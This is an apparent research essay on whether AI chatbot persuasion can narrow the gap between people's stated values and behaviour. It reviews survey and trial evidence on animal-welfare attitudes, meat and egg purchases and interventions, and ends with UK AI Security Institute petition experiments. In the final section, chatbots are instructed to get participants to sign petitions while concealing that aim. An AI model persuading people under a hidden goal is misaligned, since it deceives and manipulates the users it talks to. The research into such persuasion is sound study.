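# Can AI persuasion help people act on their own stated values?

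## Stated values, behaviour and the gap between them

The value-action gap is the difference between what people say they value and what they do. Someone may worry about the climate but fly several times a year, or object to factory farming but eat factory-farmed chicken. Psychologists and economists have studied the gap in exercise, energy use, food shopping and voting, and still disagree about its size and causes.

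Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, offer a new way of trying to narrow the gap between people's stated values and their behaviour. A chatbot can ask a person what matters to them, answer their particular objections and raise the subject again when they are about to buy something. Sellers can use the same abilities to promote their products, and a long conversation may change the person's values instead of helping them act on those values. Whether a chatbot can or should close the gap also depends on its cause. It cannot close a gap that exists only in survey answers, and perhaps should not close one that comes from an honest judgement that the better eggs cost too much.

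### Values, attitudes, intentions and behaviour

A stated value is something a person says matters to them, recorded before anyone tries to persuade them. An attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad, whether it is as concrete as a cup of coffee or as abstract as animal welfare. Faunalytics' *Do Pro-Animal Attitudes Predict Animal-Friendly Behavior?*, a guide for animal advocates, argues that a favourable attitude to a broad topic is a poor predictor of a specific act. A person can care about animal welfare without wanting to give up meat or donate to an animal charity.

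Intentions are closer than values to behaviour, which is what a person actually does. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, define intentions as instructions people give themselves, and distinguish goal intentions, which aim at an outcome, from behavioural intentions, which name an action. For example, "Eat in a way that is kinder to animals" is a goal intention, and "Buy free-range eggs on Saturday" is a behavioural intention.

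In psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's reasoned action model, a person's intention depends on their attitude to the specific act, what they take to be normal among the people around them, and how much control they think they have. A value can therefore fail to affect behaviour at several points. Someone who cares about animal welfare may never connect it with the eggs they buy, may make the connection but form no plan, or may plan to buy higher-welfare eggs and find none on the shelf. A value-consistent change is a change in behaviour that brings it closer to the values the person stated beforehand, whichever of these obstacles was in the way.

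### What people say about farm animals, and what they buy

In March 2023 the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey asked 26,376 people across the 27 EU countries about animal welfare. According to the Commission's summary, reprinted by 3tres3 (2023), 84% believed that their country should protect farmed animals better than it does. A smaller share, 60%, said they would pay more for products from welfare-friendly farms, and about 26% said they would pay up to 5% more, according to Safe Food Advocacy Europe's *Europeans think the welfare of animals in farming should be better protected*. *Public attitude to animal welfare* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2016) reports a similar gap in an earlier Eurobarometer, in which 94% thought protecting animal welfare was important, 59% said they would pay more, and 3% said they would pay more than 20% extra.

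Germany allows a closer comparison with purchases, because its large supermarket chains label meat by how the animals lived, on a scale from level 1 (the least demanding) to level 5 (organic). In *Wie sicher essen wir Deutsche?* (2025), a survey by the German polling institute forsa, 65% said they look for animal-welfare labels when they shop. Initiative Tierwohl's *forsa-Umfrage* (2026), a poll commissioned by the company that runs the scale, puts approval of the labelling at 90%. However, Initiative Tierwohl's *Haltungsform veröffentlicht Jahreszahlen* (2026) shows that, in the volumes retailers reported for 2024, organic meat made up 4.3% of the pork and 4.8% of the chicken on self-service shelves. Level 2, which means indoor housing with some extra space, made up 86.3% of the pork and 88.6% of the chicken.

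The difference between the 65% and the 4% overstates the gap between stated values and behaviour. Level 2 is itself a welfare tier, so a shopper who looks for a welfare label and buys level-2 pork has done what they told the pollster. Sales also depend on what shops stock, and Initiative Tierwohl credits the recent drift toward higher levels mainly to the retailers. The gap is harder to explain away for beef, since 62.4% of the beef on self-service shelves still came from level 1.

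Eggs in California are the better-known case, because the public voted on the issue. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk reports in *Why don't people vote like they shop* that 63% of Californian voters backed a ban on small cages for laying hens in 2008, when 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages. NC State University (2022) later estimated from supermarket scanner data that cage-free eggs made up 14% of the state's egg consumption. Economists call this mismatch the vote-buy gap.

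Statewide totals leave some doubt because voters and shoppers are not quite the same people. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) removed that doubt in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* by having the same people shop and then vote, with real food and real money. Lusk describes the set-up in *Why don't we vote like we shop*. Participants first chose between a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They were then put into groups, and each group voted on whether to ban the conventional cookie for its members. *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, an earlier account of the work, reports that in the control condition about 80% of those who had just picked a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks.

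This is good evidence that the mismatch occurs within individuals, but weaker evidence that they are failing to live up to their own values. Someone can sensibly support a ban without changing their own purchases first, because a purchase changes one cookie and the buyer bears the whole cost, whereas a ban changes everyone's cookies and spreads the cost.

### From intention to behaviour

Health psychologists have far more data on a related gap, between intention and behaviour. Sheeran and Webb cite a synthesis of 422 studies in which intentions correlated with later behaviour at r = 0.53. Squaring that figure shows that intention statistically accounts for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, give a lower share of 18 to 23%. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*,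 pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found r = 0.41, or about 17%.

Those figures are correlations, and they overstate the effect of intention. People who intend to exercise are often people who already do, so the correlation also reflects other things that help them exercise, such as a gym membership or free evenings. Experiments that change intentions and then measure behaviour give a better estimate of the effect of intention itself. In the meta-analysis of such experiments that Sheeran and Webb report, medium-to-large changes in intention produced a change in behaviour of d = 0.36, meaning 0.36 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, that moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the untreated group to about the 64th. Conner and Norman compare the two kinds of study on a single scale, and the experimental effects (r = 0.08 to 0.18) are less than half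 the size of the correlations (r = 0.40 to 0.48). We should therefore expect a chatbot that strongly raises people's intention to buy better eggs to raise their purchases by much less.

When people are sorted by whether they intended to act and whether they acted, most of the mismatch comes from those who intended to act but didn't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". On their reading of the evidence, people carry out about half of their intentions. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, describe the same method, which measures the gap as the share of intenders who fail to act. They cite a meta-analysis that put this share at 46% for physical activity.

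Some of the gap between intention and behaviour is an artefact of measurement. Jekauc and colleagues argue that measures of the two must match in target, action, context and time, but that researchers often ask people about a vague plan to exercise regularly over six months and then count the minutes they exercised last week. They suggest asking people each day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's class, and then recording who attends. Intentions also change from day to day. In one study they cite, 71% of the variance in daily intentions to be active was within individuals rather than between them. Stable intentions predict behaviour much better. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were not.

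Much of this research concerns exercise and health, where the person who acts also benefits, so the numbers may not carry over to buying food for an animal's sake. They are still a reason for some caution about stated intentions like those in forsa's *Verbraucherstudie pflanzliche und tierische Erzeugnisse* (2026), in which 40% of respondents said they want to pay more attention to buying organic or welfare-oriented animal products over the next three years. If half of them followed through, that would be 20% of respondents, and this intention is probably less likely than most to be acted on because it is vague about the action, context and time.

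### Why the gap exists, and how much of it is real

Price is the explanation with the clearest numbers. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite scanner data from American supermarkets in which cage-free white eggs cost about $1 a dozen more than conventional ones. That 56% premium is far above the increase of up to 5% that a quarter of Europeans were willing to pay. The markets and years differ, but the mismatch is so large that many people could refuse the more expensive eggs without contradicting what they told pollsters. Averages hide wide variation, and Choices' *Do consumers really know what cage free is and what it entails* notes that some consumers would pay large premiums for animal welfare and others nothing. Budgets have also tightened. In the German food ministry's 2025 survey, as reprinted by Agronoticias (2025), 59% said they watch the price of food, up from 46% in 2020.

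Animal welfare also competes with other things people care about. In the forsa survey where 65% said they look for welfare labels, 92% said they buy what tastes best, 73% valued food from their region and 70% chose mainly by what is healthy for them. Most of those respondents must hold several of these aims at once, and meat that satisfies all of them at an ordinary price may not exist. When a shopper gives up some welfare for taste, the purchase alone doesn't show whether they ranked their values and acted on the ranking or talked themselves into an exception, which Sheeran and Webb describe as one way people sometimes undermine their own intentions.

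Habit, by contrast, needs no decision. Sheeran and Webb report that a little experience with a behaviour strengthens the link between intention and action, but a lot of experience weakens it, because familiar surroundings begin to trigger the act automatically. The weekly shop is a highly practised behaviour. People also forget. In an experiment Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot what they had intended to do after a five-second delay, and 24% did when their attention was divided. These are the encouraging cases for anyone hoping to help with a message, because the person wants to act and a well-timed reminder might be enough.

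Ignorance also contributes to the gap, and some of it is deliberate. Cornish, Raubenheimer and McGreevy (2016), in *What We Know about the Public’s Level of Concern*, review surveys in which 28% of EU respondents said they knew nothing about animal farming in their country and 12% said they knew a lot. In one American study, introductory animal science students scored below chance when asked how most laying hens are housed. Paul and colleagues found some evidence that buyers of conventional eggs wrongly believe they are getting cage-free ones. A label or a chatbot could correct that belief, but it will do less for the many consumers who, as Cornish and colleagues report, actively avoid learning how farm animals live. The review also describes a public that doubts its power as consumers and leaves animal welfare to government. Norman, in *Why We Don’t Act On Our Values*, calls the general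 form of this doubt despair and argues that it can stop even people who care deeply from acting. Norman co-founded a donation platform for animal charities, and the remedy Norman proposes leans toward donating.

Unlike the explanations above, social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, implies that people may not hold the values they state. *Contrasting Attitudes towards Animal Welfare Issues within the Food Chain* describes people who, as citizens, answer questions about animal welfare in line with what they take to be the social norm, but as consumers buy products from the systems they criticised, even when alternatives are on sale. *Applying the Behavioural Change Wheel to Encourage Higher Welfare Food Choices* reports that 30% of British consumers said they were very concerned about environmental issues, but only 5% turned that concern into ethical food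 choices. Price or habit presumably held back some of those who reported concern but didn't act on it. Others may never have been very concerned, in which case their behaviour didn't conflict with their values.

The same tendency distorts reports of behaviour. Conner and Norman cite a review in which intention and people's sense of control together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour but only 20% of the variation in objectively measured behaviour. Flattering answers can therefore make the gap look too big when people overstate the value, or too small when they overstate the deed. Nobody has cleanly separated how much each of these causes contributes to the farm-animal gap, but price and overstatement together could plausibly account for much of it. Persuasion would then have less of the gap to close than one would expect from the headline surveys.

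### What would count as evidence

Researchers could show that an AI system had helped people act on their own values by recording those values before the persuasion, observing behaviour, using a randomised control group, and later checking that people stand by what they did.

Researchers have to record people's stated values first, because people adjust what they profess to fit what they are doing. Cornish and colleagues describe a British study in which people eating dried beef expressed less moral concern for animals than people eating nuts. This is a small example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's beliefs and actions conflict. But asking about values can itself affect behaviour. Conner and Norman cite an experiment in which asking people how much they would regret not exercising made their intentions a better predictor of measured visits to a sports centre.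 Researchers can deal with this by asking the treated group and the control group the same questions at the same time.

Researchers have to observe behaviour rather than ask people about it, both for the reasons already given and because a conversation with a persuasive chatbot makes it obvious which answer would make the participant look good. Attitude outcomes, which record what people say they think or support, are easy to collect at the end of a chat, but behavioural outcomes, such as signatures, payments or purchases, are more useful evidence.

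German milk sales show why a control group matters. Between 2023 and 2024, according to Initiative Tierwohl, the share of milk sold as level 3 rose from 41.3% to 76.6%, while the share with no label fell from 44.9% to 5.5%. Much of the rise therefore probably came from shops labelling milk they already sold. A shopping assistant launched in January 2024 and judged only against its users' earlier purchases would have seemed very effective, even if it had changed nothing. Random assignment removes this problem because both groups see the same changes in the shops.

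The later check guards against pressure and passing moods. Intentions shift from day to day, so someone who buys something five minutes after a moving conversation may want to undo the purchase a few days later. The check is imperfect because people also defend what they have already done, and it does not settle which of a person's values should count.

Even a well-run trial can mislead if it reports only an average. The following numbers are an illustration and come from no study. Suppose that a share *p* of people hold a value and want to act on it, and that everyone else does not want the behaviour in question. A message raises the behaviour by *a* among the holders and by *b* among the others. The average effect is then

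*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Now count the people who act consistently with their values, meaning holders who do the thing and non-holders who refrain. Every extra holder who acts adds one to that count, and every extra non-holder who acts removes one. The change in the consistent share is therefore

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The table gives three cases, with results in percentage points (pp), the plain difference between two percentages.

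| Share holding the value (*p*) | Effect on holders (*a*) | Effect on others (*b*) | Average effect | Change in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 14 pp | 10 pp |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 14 pp | 2.8 pp |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 14 pp | −2.8 pp |

If researchers published only the average effect, all three cases would look equally successful. In the top row, the message mostly moves people who already wanted to act. In the middle row, it pushes everyone equally, and people acting against their own wishes cancel two thirds of the gain in consistency among those who wanted to act. In the bottom row, those who wanted to act are a minority, so the same equal push leaves the population less consistent than before. Real populations also include people with no view either way, who would add to the average effect without changing the consistency figure.

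Overstated values also distort the measure of consistency. Suppose that, in the top row, 10 of the 60 people in every 100 who profess the value did so only to look good and do not want the behaviour, but the message moves them by the same 20 pp. The trial would still report a 10 pp gain in consistency, although the true gain would be 6 pp.

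## Reminding people of a value they already hold

Someone can care about animals and still not think of them when ordering lunch. Value activation means prompting a person, just before a choice, to think of a value they already hold. It requires no new facts or arguments, so it is about the simplest way to try to narrow the value-action gap. Psychologists have tested it without AI, and researchers and animal advocates have also tested leaflets, films, lectures and pledges. Their results provide a base rate for chatbots, meaning the effect size to expect before we know anything about a particular chatbot.

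### How a reminder could change a choice

Suppose a customer is about to order a beef burger and sees a sign asking whether they consider animal welfare important. If they think yes, the burger conflicts with a value they have just affirmed, and they may feel the discomfort of cognitive dissonance. They can relieve it by ordering something else, or by keeping the burger and changing a belief, for example by deciding that cows don't feel much or that this one probably had a decent life. They can also stop reading the sign or put up with the discomfort. A reminder can therefore make people think of the value, and even make them uncomfortable, without changing what they eat.

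Bouwman, Bolderdijk and colleagues (2022), in *Do you consider animal welfare to be important?*, argue that asking people whether they value animal welfare works better than telling them that it matters. Meat eaters already know that meat harms animals and are used to not thinking about it, so information may add little. Telling them what to do can also provoke reactance, the urge to resist when their freedom seems threatened. People who answer a question give their own reasons and commit to them, which makes eating meat harder to justify.

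Attachment to meat seems to affect how people react to a moral appeal. In *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026), an animal-welfare appeal raised the intention to buy plant-based meat only among people who were weakly attached to meat, and it backfired among others.

There is also some evidence that feeling conflicted itself matters. In *Meating Conflict*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2022) collected six-day food diaries from 555 German meat eaters, two thirds of whom reported at least some conflict about eating meat. Those who felt more conflict ate meat slightly less often (r = −0.18). In an experiment with 189 people, mostly North Americans, about half wrote down their two strongest arguments or feelings for eating meat and their two strongest against it. The others did the same for vaccination. The first group felt more conflicted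 about meat (d = 0.34) and intended more strongly to eat less of it (d = 0.37). However, when everyone could give part of a possible $10 bonus to an animal charity, the two groups gave nearly the same amount, $1.93 and $1.79 on average. This was the only outcome that cost participants money, but it is only indirect evidence about meals, because giving to a charity is a different act from eating less meat.

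### A question on a restaurant banner

Bouwman and colleagues first ran an online study with 735 Dutch adults who ate meat. Participants imagined having lunch at a zoo or a hospital. About a third answered the question "Do you consider animal welfare to be important?", another third answered the same question about health, and the rest answered no question. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how uncomfortable they would feel choosing a lunch with meat and how strongly they intended to choose a vegetarian one.

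Among those asked about animal welfare, 94.4% said it was important to them. Their average discomfort was 2.26, compared with 1.94 in the group asked no question. Their average intention was 3.11, compared with 2.67, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect through discomfort was stronger among people who saw themselves as environmentally friendly. Imagining a zoo did not make animal welfare more prominent in people's minds than imagining a hospital did.

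The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers dropped the 14 people who said animal welfare was not important but could not drop similar people from the comparison group, which answered no question. Even if every such person had the lowest possible intention, including them would account for only about 0.10 of the 0.44-point difference.

It is less clear that discomfort produced the stronger intention. The researchers measured both in the same sitting, and someone who already leans vegetarian would probably report more of each. People asked the health question also reported a somewhat higher intention (2.93) but no extra discomfort (1.91), although the question's overall effect was not statistically significant. Some of the effect may come just from thinking about reasons to eat less meat.

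The researchers then tested the question in a restaurant at the Dutch zoo Ouwehands Dierenpark. For 29 days in September and October 2021, they alternated between no sign and three versions of a banner by the till with matching posters behind the counter. One version displayed the question, another advertised the vegetarian burgers as a convenient, animal-friendly choice at the same price, and the third did both. The restaurant sold 1,883 burgers in that time.

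| Sign in the restaurant | Vegetarian share of burgers sold |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Advertisement only | 6.5% |
| Question and advertisement | 9.1% |
| Question only | 9.9% |

The share of burgers that were vegetarian differed significantly across the four conditions (p = .009), but the association was weak (Cramér's V = 0.078, on a scale from 0 to 1). Compared with no sign, the question roughly doubled the vegetarian share, an increase of 5.2 percentage points.

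The plain advertisement is the better baseline for isolating the effect of the question, because any sign reminds customers that vegetarian burgers exist. The difference between the two is 3.4 percentage points, and Bouwman and colleagues report no significance test for it. If the restaurant sold about 470 burgers under each condition, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 7 percentage points. The combined sign did nearly as well as the question alone, so the difference is less likely to be due to luck.

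Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if every burger were a separate decision. Families order together, and customers on the same day share the same weather and menu. The researchers switched the signs every two to four days, so an unusual weekend could have affected one condition more than another, and employees moved the signs on two days in the first week. The figures also leave out customers who bought something other than a burger, and don't cover what anyone ate for dinner.

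The setting was favourable. The vegetarian burger cost the same as the beef burger and was available at the same counter, so customers could act on any discomfort immediately. Bouwman and colleagues warn that the question may have less effect, or even backfire, where the alternative is expensive or hard to find.

No one recorded the customers' values beforehand either, so we can't be sure that the extra vegetarian orders were value-consistent changes. Asking the yes-or-no question first would not have helped much, because nearly everybody says yes. Some of those people think eating animals is fine if the animals lived well, and a higher-welfare beef burger might suit their values at least as well as a vegetarian one. Researchers studying value-consistent change would need to ask people what they think their concern for animals requires of them.

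### Changing the belief instead of the meal

In 2012, Bastian and colleagues reported that people who care about animals but also eat them ease this conflict partly by seeing those animals as having less of a mind. People can eat an animal with a clearer conscience if they believe it can't suffer or make plans. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated two of the original experiments with a much larger sample, 959 American meat eaters, in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*.

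In one experiment, each participant saw captioned pictures of a cow and a lamb. They read that one animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. They then rated how far each animal had 15 mental capacities, including pain, fear and planning. They gave the animal bound for slaughter an average of 4.66 out of 7 and the other 4.81. The effect size was d = 0.30, somewhat smaller than the 0.40 in the original study, which had only 66 participants.

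The finding has held up well, but the shift is small. The d of 0.30 comes from comparing each person's two ratings, which makes small shifts easy to detect. The difference of 0.15 points is only about 0.15 standard deviations of the spread between people. The experiment also did not measure whether lowering the rating made anyone feel better, so dissonance remains an inferred explanation.

In the other experiment, participants rated several animals from a list of 32. They were less willing to eat the animals they credited with more of a mind (r = −0.45). When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of animals, the relationship almost disappeared (r = −0.06). People who credited animals in general with more of a mind were barely less willing to eat them. A chatbot that convinces someone that pigs are clever may therefore not change how much pork they eat.

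People can also protect a belief by avoiding information that might challenge it. In the online study by Bouwman and colleagues, participants chose between a beef and a vegetarian cheeseburger and could first click for more information about either. Of the regular meat eaters, 23.3% looked up animal welfare, compared with 48.1% of those who ate meat occasionally. Of the participants who looked it up, 61.5% chose the vegetarian burger, compared with 16.2% of those who didn't.

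People who were already considering the vegetarian burger had more reason to look at the information, so we can't conclude that it changed their minds. The people who looked also felt more discomfort about meat than those who didn't. Discomfort may have led them to look, or not looking may have kept the others comfortable, and a one-time survey can't separate these explanations. Either way, the people with the most to learn are the least likely to ask for information. A banner by the till can still reach them, but a chatbot can't if they close it or never open it.

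### Trials that measured what people ate

Results from one restaurant are weak evidence for a forecast. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled 41 studies of attempts to reduce consumption of all meat and animal products, with 112 interventions and about 87,000 participants. To be included, a study had to be a randomised trial with an untreated control group and measure consumption at least a day after the treatment began. It also needed at least 25 people in each group, or at least ten clusters, such as school classes, in total. The zoo trial would probably not have qualified, because the researchers alternated the signs and don't say they assigned days at random.

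The pooled effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). In a canteen where 85% of the main dishes sold contain meat, an effect of that size would lower that share by about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate was smaller for appeals to animal welfare (0.03) and slightly larger for appeals to health (0.08) and the environment (0.09), but all three confidence intervals included zero.

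The true average may be even lower. Journals tend to publish positive results, and when Green and colleagues corrected for this, the pooled effect fell to 0.01 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Weaker designs also produce larger effects. Adding 22 studies that narrowly failed the selection rules raised the pooled effect from 0.07 to 0.20. This explains why earlier reviews, which accepted intentions and hypothetical choices as outcomes, reached more optimistic conclusions.

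In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a forum post about the meta-analysis, Green adds that 95 of the 112 results were statistically insignificant in the original papers. Green acknowledges that many of the trials were too small to detect an effect of this size, so an insignificant result doesn't mean the intervention did nothing. A commenter objected that a cheap intervention can be worth paying for even if its effect is small, and Green largely agreed. The objection matters for AI because one more conversation with a chatbot costs very little.

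Three trials of a documentary show how a study of intentions can mislead. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested *Good For Us*, a 20-minute film by the advocacy group The Humane League. The film covers health, the environment and animal welfare, and includes footage from factory farms. The control group watched a motivational talk of the same length.

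In the trial that measured intentions, 300 people said right after the video how their consumption was likely to change over the next week. In the documentary group, 68% intended to eat less meat and animal products, compared with 20% in the control group. Judged by this result alone, the film would reasonably seem a great success.

The trial that measured eating recruited 649 people from the same online platform and contacted them again about 12 days later. The researchers presented the follow-up as an unrelated study and added questions about other foods so that participants would not guess which answers the researchers wanted. The documentary group reported eating a third of an ounce less meat and animal products per week than the control group (95% confidence interval from 6.1 ounces less to 5.5 ounces more). Their attitudes to animals, health and the environment had not changed measurably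 either.

Mathur and colleagues then tried a stronger treatment on people who had taken part in nutrition research or asked about doing so. After the film, participants could pledge to cut down on particular foods, and 60% made at least one pledge. Those who pledged picked a date and a strategy, and a week later received an email reminding them of both. After two weeks, the treated group reported eating 2.5 ounces less per week than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a third of the participants answered the follow-up, so a moderate effect remains possible. Still, the film, pledge, plan and personal reminder are much the same tools a chatbot would use.

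### Trials with larger effects

A more recent film trial had a better result. *Worldviews and Behavior* (2024), Kramer and Landry's registration for the trial, describes showing students at a Canadian business school 16 minutes on industrial pig farming from the Australian documentary *Dominion*. A control group watched a film about forest fungi. Everyone chose a meal from a café menu before the film, straight after it and a week later. They had a roughly 50% chance of winning a voucher for one of their choices, so the choices had some real consequences.

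Faunalytics' *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?* reports on a study of 1,149 students. Among those who saw *Dominion*, the share choosing meat fell by 27% straight after the film and was still 13.5% below its starting level a week later. The control group showed no significant shift toward meatless meals. Both declines are relative. According to Farm Transparency Project's *Meat consumption is rising. Could this animal cruelty video slow it down?*, the share choosing meat was 90.1% before the film and 77.9% a week after it, a fall of 12.2 percentage points.

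That is a large effect for 15 minutes of film. *Dominion* may be more powerful than *Good For Us*. Many viewers reported sadness and disgust, but only shame was associated with switching to a meatless meal. The studies also measured different outcomes. The students made a single menu choice after watching a film about pig farming, and many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Mathur and colleagues asked about a whole week of eating and hid the connection with the film. Viewers of *Dominion* also reported a larger fall in weekly meat consumption than the control group, but the same guess could have influenced what they reported.

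Sales records avoid that problem. In Murray, Meleady and Hodson's *Seeing Animals, Choosing Plants*, a British university cafeteria put photographs of live animals next to the meat dishes on its menus in 2025, such as a pig beside the pork gyros. The researchers compared 3,674 meals sold from matched menus with and without the pictures. With the pictures, the vegetarian share of meals was 2.7 percentage points higher, at 17.9% compared with 15.2% (p = .029). The paper reports this as 22% higher odds, which corresponds to an 18% relative increase in the vegetarian share.

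The photographs remind people where meat comes from and leave them to supply the value themselves, much as the banner in the zoo did. But the cafeteria study compared two short periods without a second cafeteria as a control, so other changes between them could have contributed to the effect. The researchers also dropped two of the days with pictures, and the matching days without them, because the menus had not gone to plan. The effect was close to the threshold of statistical significance, so the study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

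Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, found much larger differences in much smaller samples. After a 42-minute video on farming and the environment, 72.7% of viewers used a café voucher on a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29.4% of a control group. The analysis covered 39 people, excluding those who never used the voucher and a few who used it after learning what the study was about. In a second study, of 102 students, about 20% of those who saw a video on the environment or on ethics chose a vegan formal dinner, compared with none of the control group. Neither video's effect was statistically significant on its own.

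Hankins and colleagues also cite some of the best evidence that information can have a lasting effect. Jalil and colleagues found that students who attended a 50-minute lecture on food and the climate, with added information on health, reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, and the reduction lasted three years. According to Green's post, the lecture replaced an ordinary economics class, and the researchers tracked what the students ate in college dining halls. Green thinks highly of the trial but knows of no easy way to repeat it at scale, since it depends on professors giving up a lecture.

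Two other trials suggest that practical help works better than a pledge. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to eat less meat cut down more than a waiting-list group during the month, but three months later the two groups had reduced their consumption equally. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* reports a trial that gave volunteers free meat substitutes, recipes and information for four weeks. At the end of the four weeks, they were eating 63 grams less meat a day than the control group, from a starting point of about 130 grams. At eight weeks, a month after the free food ended, they were still eating 39 grams less. The trial relied on food diaries from 115 volunteers, so it may overstate the effect, and the free food made the change easier than a message can.

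### Less beef, more chicken

Campaigns against red and processed meat appear to work better than campaigns against meat in general. In a separate analysis of 17 such studies, Green and colleagues found a pooled effect of 0.25 standard deviations, more than three times the effect for all meat and animal products. But these studies recorded only how much red and processed meat people ate, so participants who replaced beef with chicken or fish would count as successes.

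Green and colleagues think this replacement is likely. Many health guidelines recommend it, and replacing steak with chicken is easier and more socially acceptable than giving up both. But it is probably worse for animals, because a cow yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken. Replacing beef with the same weight of chicken therefore means raising far more animals, often in worse conditions. Green's post describes a society-wide switch from beef to chicken as "probably a disaster" for anyone who cares about animal welfare.

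Whether switching from beef to chicken fits a person's values depends on the value they stated beforehand. It fits if they wanted to lower their carbon footprint or eat less red meat for their health. If they said they cared about farm animals, the switch goes against that value, even though a study that measured only red meat would record an improvement. Researchers testing a chatbot should therefore record every kind of meat people eat, along with eggs and fish. The cafeteria study recorded the meats separately and found no sign of a switch to chicken. With the photographs on the menu, the share of meals with chicken fell from 57.1% to 56.0% and the share with pork from 15.9% to 14.3%, while beef and fish hardly changed.

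### A base rate for AI

For a share *p* of meals, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the change in the share by this number gives an effect that can be compared across the trials and with those in the meta-analysis. The conversions below for the two sales studies and for *Dominion* are approximate and based on the published shares. The figure for *Dominion* compares viewers with their own earlier choices and does not adjust for any change in the control group.

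| Evidence | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bouwman and colleagues, question against no sign | Burgers sold, on the spot | 0.25 |
| Bouwman and colleagues, question against advertisement | Burgers sold, on the spot | 0.14 |
| Murray and colleagues, animal photographs | Meals sold, on the spot | 0.08 |
| Kramer and Landry, *Dominion* | Menu choice, a week later | 0.41 |
| Mathur and colleagues, film alone | Reported eating, 12 days later | 0.01 |
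| Mathur and colleagues, film, pledge and reminder | Reported eating, two weeks later | 0.09 |
| Green and colleagues, all interventions | Consumption, at least a day later | 0.07 |
| Green and colleagues, animal-welfare appeals | Consumption, at least a day later | 0.03 |

A reasonable starting estimate for the effect of a chatbot that talks to people about farm animals, but doesn't intervene when they choose their meals, is 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations. If 85% of their meals contained meat before, that is a fall of about 1 to 2.5 percentage points. A reminder at the moment of ordering, with a good alternative at the same price, might shift that one order by 3 to 5 percentage points, though this is based on two field studies with weak designs. The *Dominion* trial shows that a larger effect is possible, but it is a single trial with one group of students.

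These averages cover everyone in a trial, including people who never wanted to eat less meat. If 60% of participants wanted to and the message affected only them, an average effect of 0.07 would mean an effect of about 0.12 on those who held the value. That would be more encouraging for persuasion that aims only to help people act on their own values, but the effect would still be small.

An AI system could improve on these results because, unlike a banner, it can respond to what a person says. It can answer someone who says that cows don't feel much, or suggest a particular dish when someone mentions what they like to eat. Finding out whether such conversations change more meals than films and leaflets do will require large trials of the chatbots themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 82.5% in the share of people choosing meat at a single meal, researchers would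 need about 3,400 people in each group. In the meta-analysis, the median study that assigned individuals to treatments had 132 participants in total.

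## Getting people to act on a cause they support: petitions and donations

Some of the largest trials of whether chatbots can change what people do, and not only what they think, used petitions and small donations. Both are much easier than changing one's diet. Signing a petition, for example, is free and only has to be done once. Many people who see a petition already agree with it, so the task is often mobilisation, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold. Mobilisation is the kind of persuasion that comes closest to helping people act on their own values.

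### Nearly twice as many signatures

In September 2025 and March 2026, a team working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had leading chatbots talk to people in Britain about real petitions. The two experiments collected 8,000 and 9,950 responses from a total of 14,779 people, some of whom took part in both. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of such research, with over 80,000 participants.

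Each participant first rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported one of eight petitions and the organisation behind it. About four fifths then talked with a chatbot that was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Everyone then rated the petition again and saw a pop-up window where they could sign it. Those who signed entered a name and an email address, which went to the real petition website.

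The chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September and by 19.7 in March. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that about 21% signed without the persuasive conversation and about 40% signed with it, which fits the March result. The March experiment used newer models, different instructions and two new petitions, and any of these could explain the larger effect.

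The March result is about 0.48 standard deviations when converted in the same way as the food trials. This is roughly twice the effect of the question on the zoo's banner and about seven times the average effect of attempts to get people to eat less meat and fewer animal products. The conversations lasted only two to ten exchanges.

The choice of comparison group makes the chatbots' contribution look somewhat larger than it was. People in that group saw the petition but chatted about something else, while the others spent several minutes thinking about the petition's subject just before the pop-up appeared. A short leaflet on that subject might have produced some of the same signatures, and a third group that read one would have shown how much the conversation itself added.

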